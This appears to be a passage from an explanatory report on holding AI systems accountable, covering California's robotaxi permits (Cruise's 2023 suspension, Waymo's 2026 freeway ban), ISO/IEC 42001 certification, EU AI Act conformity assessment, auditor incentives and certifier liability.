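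On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. It soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to update their software, and its chief executive resigned.

Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. That was a weak deterrent, since General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not run its San Francisco service without them. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

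A crash database would have recorded the collision as one injury crash, initially caused by a human driver. The DMV learned of the dragging, which was the car's mistake, only because a second agency had the information. The current rules still let the department suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and it can demand the recorded data, which makes an incomplete account easier to expose.

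### Construction zones on the freeway

*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

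According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May, which led to restrictions and corrective measures. In June, TechCrunch reported that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones. Such a recall usually means a software change. The November incidents suggest that the earlier measures were not enough, though the cause may have been different.

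The three cars that entered one closure also show a weakness in the mileage calculations, which treat failures as independent. One human driver misreading a row of cones tells us little about whether the next will, but cars running the same software may all misread it. A single fault could therefore put many road workers at risk in one night.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating until an investigation is complete. The department therefore did not have to wait for a worker to be hurt or weigh the incidents against Waymo's good record in the city. That record was based on crashes and on surface streets, so it could not have revealed the problem.

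The order covers both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still serve city streets, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company will continue testing with trained specialists. The new rules expressly allow partial restrictions like this one, by road type, fleet size, hours or weather. A regulator that can only ban a whole service may hesitate to act on a fault that affects one part of it.

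Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the other states where it offered them, although California's order did not apply there. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the second such halt in 2026. California's restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

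By 30 November the company had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops. The DMV can immediately suspend cars with an open federal recall of their driving system, but it does not have to.

### A permit the state can withdraw

California's permit system comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than most arrangements for testing AI. Each permit names a company that must answer for its cars and prove that it can pay for the damage they cause. A collision is easier to recognise and count than an unfair hiring decision, and police officers, other drivers and road workers may witness a mistake. The company must report crashes, even embarrassing ones. The DMV can question the company, and it used its power to restrict or suspend permits in 2023 and 2026.

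The DMV's decisions face few checks inside the department. A company can request a hearing within five days of an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the department's director or a DMV employee decides the case. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. This protects the public if the restriction is justified, but a company restricted by mistake could lose weeks of business.

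California does not require pedestrians' consent before it permits companies to test driverless cars on public roads. The EU's Article 60a requires consent from test subjects but leaves it unclear whether passers-by count as test subjects. Asking every pedestrian would be impossible, so in practice their protection depends on the permit's conditions and on what the public can learn about those conditions.

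Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff in unusual situations, so its crash figures reflect the combined performance of the cars and staff. The figures do not show how often a car needed help or how it would have performed without it. Waymo says that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with good industry practice. The company must describe this assistance, including communication delays, in its safety case, but the deployment rules do not require it to publish that document.

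IIHS's president, David Harkey, called current data collection inadequate for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion. Federal rules could require every company to report its driverless miles by software version and road type. Outsiders could then check whether a new release was crashing more often. Counting cars that drove into a construction zone without hitting anything would require a separate report.

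## Certification: ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU conformity assessment

Most AI products don't need a permit like the one Waymo needs from California to run its cars. Some of the companies behind them instead hire a private body to certify how they manage AI, usually against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, which many providers will be able to do themselves.

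### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO (2025) defines an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that the organisation needs a policy, assigned roles, risk controls and a routine for continual improvement. The organisation records its chosen controls in a statement of applicability. A certificate attests that the organisation runs such a system within a stated scope.

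The triage company could meet the standard by assessing the risk of missed emergencies, setting a target, measuring its results and acting when it falls short. Auditors must check whether the company has achieved its objectives, but the company sets those objectives itself. If it decided that missing one emergency in 20 was tolerable and documented its reasons, it could meet that target and be certified, while a competitor with a stricter target might struggle to meet it.

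### Two stages, then a visit every year

The audit rules come from a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and an AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of the clauses in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

In stage 1, auditors study the design of the management system on paper and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe work and examine records to check whether the company follows its own policies. If they find a major nonconformity (a serious failure to meet the standard), the company must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. The auditors are not allowed to make the final decision on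 certification.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole management system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewal. It agrees the dates with the company in advance, although it can come unannounced to investigate a complaint.

A company may refuse to show auditors its source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system properly without them, and if it can't, the audit cannot go ahead.

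Auditors see only a sample of the company's records, and the certifier must include a disclaimer about this in its report. Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, five of which lack a proper risk assessment. If the auditors check ten systems at random, their chance of missing all five is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 58%.

If auditors draw a new sample of ten in each of the next two yearly audits, the chance of missing the fault all three times falls to about 20%. They can do better by picking the riskiest systems, but will do worse if the company steers them towards its tidiest files. Auditors are also sampling records of how the company works, so even a hundred well-kept risk assessments would give no upper bound on how often the triage tool misses an infection.

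### Who checks the certifier

Buyers look for a certificate from an accredited certifier because anyone can issue one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its certificate comes from Schellman, a firm accredited by the American body ANAB. Britain, the Netherlands, Canada, India and Singapore also have accreditation programmes. These programmes cover firms that audit how organisations manage AI. Singapore has a separate scheme for firms that test AI applications.

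ISO published the AI supplement in July 2025, about a year and a half after the standard it supports. Canada's accreditation body had already used a draft to accredit its first certifier. Under the final version, the audit team must understand AI and the client's technical field, and must be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. Certifiers may not advise their certification clients on AI or risk management, carry out those clients' internal audits, or outsource the certification audit. They must also calculate the audit time by a set method and cannot cut the total, which makes it harder to win clients by offering a quick audit.

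Jose Costa, whose firm was the first that Canada accredited, warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms. The trade announcement *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* warns of a possible "wild west" of AI auditors. Both warnings come from businesses that sell accredited audits, but the concern is sound, because nobody outside an unaccredited firm has to check its competence or impartiality.

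Accreditation bodies can also suspend the certifiers they accredit. In June 2026 the British accreditation body, UKAS, issued a statement about its suspension of the BBA, which certifies construction products.

### Reading a certificate

Automation Anywhere, an American company that sells software for automating office work, received its certificate on 21 October 2025. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) expires three years later. Its scope covers all the company's AI-based automation products, including AI agents, its own models, and language models from outside suppliers. The certificate also lists the departments involved, one site in San Jose, California, and the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used.

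This scope is broad, and a customer can at least see that it covers the product they want to buy. A narrower certificate might cover a single product or office while the company's advertising mentions only "ISO 42001". Certifiers must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

The certificate contains no error rates, test results or pass marks. It doesn't list the controls the company chose, which are in the separate statement of applicability. It also omits the number of days the auditors spent, the records they sampled and the faults they found. For most of this information, a customer would need the audit report, which the certifier cannot normally release without the company's consent.

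A-LIGN also states on the certificate that it does not certify the company's products, processes or services. The AI supplement requires a warning of this kind. AWS accurately tells its customers that an independent party has validated its steps to manage AI risks. It also suggests that this gives customers further assurance about their own ability to build AI applications responsibly. An audit of AWS cannot support that suggestion, since a hospital can build a dangerous triage tool on a well-managed cloud service.

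### The EU procedure for high-risk systems

An EU conformity assessment applies to a particular high-risk AI system. The provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical documentation describes how the provider built and tested the system and includes the test reports.

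Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and plans for later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outside body reviews the system first. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, this is the procedure for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring. The company in the earlier example could therefore approve its own tool for ranking job applicants.

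Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require outside review. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission recognises for this purpose), or official specifications in their place, can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

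AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's assessment procedure. The triage tool may be a medical device, and the Act also lists emergency triage as a sensitive use. Where both apply, the 2026 amendment requires the medical device procedure, which usually involves a notified body for software of this kind. If the tool were not a medical device, its provider would assess it without a notified body.

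| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU internal control | EU review by a notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | A certifier hired by the company | The provider | An outside body, usually chosen by the provider |
| What they examine | Management of AI within a stated scope | One system's documentation and the provider's quality management | The same, with access to data and the power to run tests |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly audits | No fixed expiry | Up to four years for sensitive uses, five for regulated products |
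| Who can act on a failure | The certifier | The market surveillance authority | The notified body and the authority |

Most customers can't tell from the CE mark which procedure the provider used. The Act defines the mark as the provider's own indication that the system meets the requirements, so it isn't proof of an outside test. But under the Act, an authority can demand the technical documentation behind the mark, order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and impose fines, none of which an ISO certifier can do.

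The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. The provider must state the accuracy of its system in the instructions for use, which gives the hospital a number it can hold the provider to.

### When the system changes

A system needs a new EU assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the triage company extended its tool from adults to children, the tool would probably need a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in the documentation beforehand.

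This is a workable compromise, because a full assessment after every small update would discourage repairs. How well it works depends largely on how precisely the provider describes its plans. An authority can check a plan to "retrain the model monthly and withdraw any version that misses more than 2% of emergencies", whereas a plan to "improve the model from time to time" would allow almost any change.

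A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must promptly tell its certifier about major changes to its management system, ownership or key staff. NABCB's examples of such changes do not include replacing the model inside a product. If the company follows its usual procedure for updates, auditors may first look at the new model at the next yearly visit, and only if it falls in their sample.

### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

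On 19 October 2026 the European Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026 in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It is the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. Now that the reference is published, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, although much of the work behind it may be reusable. Following a quality management standard cannot by itself show that a system is accurate or that its training data are suitable.

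More harmonised standards would give providers clearer criteria but could also reduce outside review, because once the standards cover facial recognition, a provider that applies them in full can choose internal control. The people who write the standards will therefore help decide both what counts as good enough and who checks it. On 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the standards arrive late or deal poorly with fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own specifications.

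Notified bodies are also still preparing to assess AI. Those that already assess products such as medical devices can examine the AI in those products if national authorities have checked their competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission can extend outside review to hiring and other sensitive uses, but must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It can also investigate a notified body's competence and withdraw the body's designation if the national authority fails to act.

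### What a customer gains

A certificate gives a buyer known criteria and an outside examiner. A hospital's contract could require the triage company to hold an accredited certificate, supply the statement of applicability and latest audit report, and report any suspension within a week. Losing the certificate would then breach the contract. In Bovens's terms, the hospital would be the forum, and the certifier would supply it with evidence.

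The certifier must suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or blocks the yearly audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company hasn't solved the problem by the end of the suspension, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

Outsiders can also complain to the certifier. The injured patient's family could ask it to examine whether the triage company's management system had worked. The certifier would have to consider the complaint and, whenever possible, tell the family the outcome. The certifier, the family and the company would decide together whether to make the outcome public. Complaining is cheaper than going to court, but it offers no compensation.

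Certification also costs money, which matters more to a start-up than to Amazon. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency NTIA, says that rigorous voluntary certification could help buyers and encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness. It also reports the worry that compulsory certification before release would protect established companies from new competitors.

Canada's accreditation body found ISO/IEC 42001 too general to stand alone for risky uses. After a pilot, it recommended adding sector-specific schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already have. ISO allows a product certifier to reuse the management certificate instead of repeating the same checks. A scheme for triage tools could combine an audit of the company with a maximum rate of missed emergencies, measured on patients from the hospital that will use the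 tool.

### The client pays

The company being audited chooses the certifier and pays its fees. A certifier that refuses a certificate may lose years of income from that company, which can try another certifier. Separating auditors from decision-makers and banning consultancy reduce this pressure, but the certifier still depends on its clients for income. Accreditation bodies may face a milder version of the same problem, since certifiers pay them too. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, for example, refers certifiers to its fee schedule.

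Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Under the usual system, each industrial plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

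The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than rechecking a judgement that a risk assessment was "adequate". Even so, accreditation bodies could try something similar by assigning certifiers to companies that make high-risk systems, or by sending a second team to repeat a few audits.

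### When a certifier answers for its work

The best-known case about a certifier's liability concerns breast implants that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP needed a notified body to assess its quality system before it could put the CE mark on its implants, and the German certification company TÜV Rheinland did the assessment. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and many of the women affected sued TÜV Rheinland.

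One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory several times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but had neither examined business records nor ordered tests of the implants. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU held that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, or to make unannounced visits. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court held that national law determines when a failure to do so entitles a patient to damages.

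National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable to some of the women who had sued. The EU has since required notified bodies to audit medical device manufacturers without notice at least once every five years.

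The fraud shows how an audit of a quality system can miss a dangerous product if auditors rely on what the manufacturer chooses to show them. The rulings suggest that a certifier's legal position depends heavily on the warnings it had. The certifier might have a good defence if the triage company hid its error logs, but a much weaker one if the certifier had read several complaints about missed infections and renewed the certificate without investigating.

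Someone harmed by an AI system would probably find it harder to sue an ISO certifier than a notified body. EU law gave TÜV Rheinland its role in order to protect patients, and notified bodies under the AI Act have a comparable public role, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a voluntary arrangement between a company and a certifier. The AI supplement requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. But according to a note in ISO's final draft, this "is not product liability" and covers only damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001. Courts have not yet tested how that distinction would apply to an injured patient.

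### Do certified companies do better?

No published study appears to compare the error rates or incidents of AI systems from certified and uncertified companies. A simple comparison could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. Researchers could instead compare certified companies with companies that have applied and are waiting for their audit, using the same definition of an incident for both.

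Documented failures of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are also hard to find, but that is weak evidence that the certificates work. Certifiers must confirm a certificate's status to anyone who asks, but they do not have to publish audit findings, so a lax audit could stay hidden for years.

Anthropic's case shows how little an outsider can conclude from a company's certification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included an ISO/IEC 42001 entry since October 2025, but it doesn't give the certifier, the scope or any findings. Anthropic makes the certificate available separately. The company's test incidents of 2026 and the gap in its safety filter raise questions about how it managed suppliers and monitored safeguards, both of which a management system should cover.

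These incidents do not prove that the certificate was undeserved. A company can meet the standard and still make mistakes, and the tests may have been outside the certificate's scope. Anthropic also investigated the incidents and tightened its controls, as a certified company should. Its certifier could check at the next yearly audit whether the new controls work, but would not have to publish its findings.
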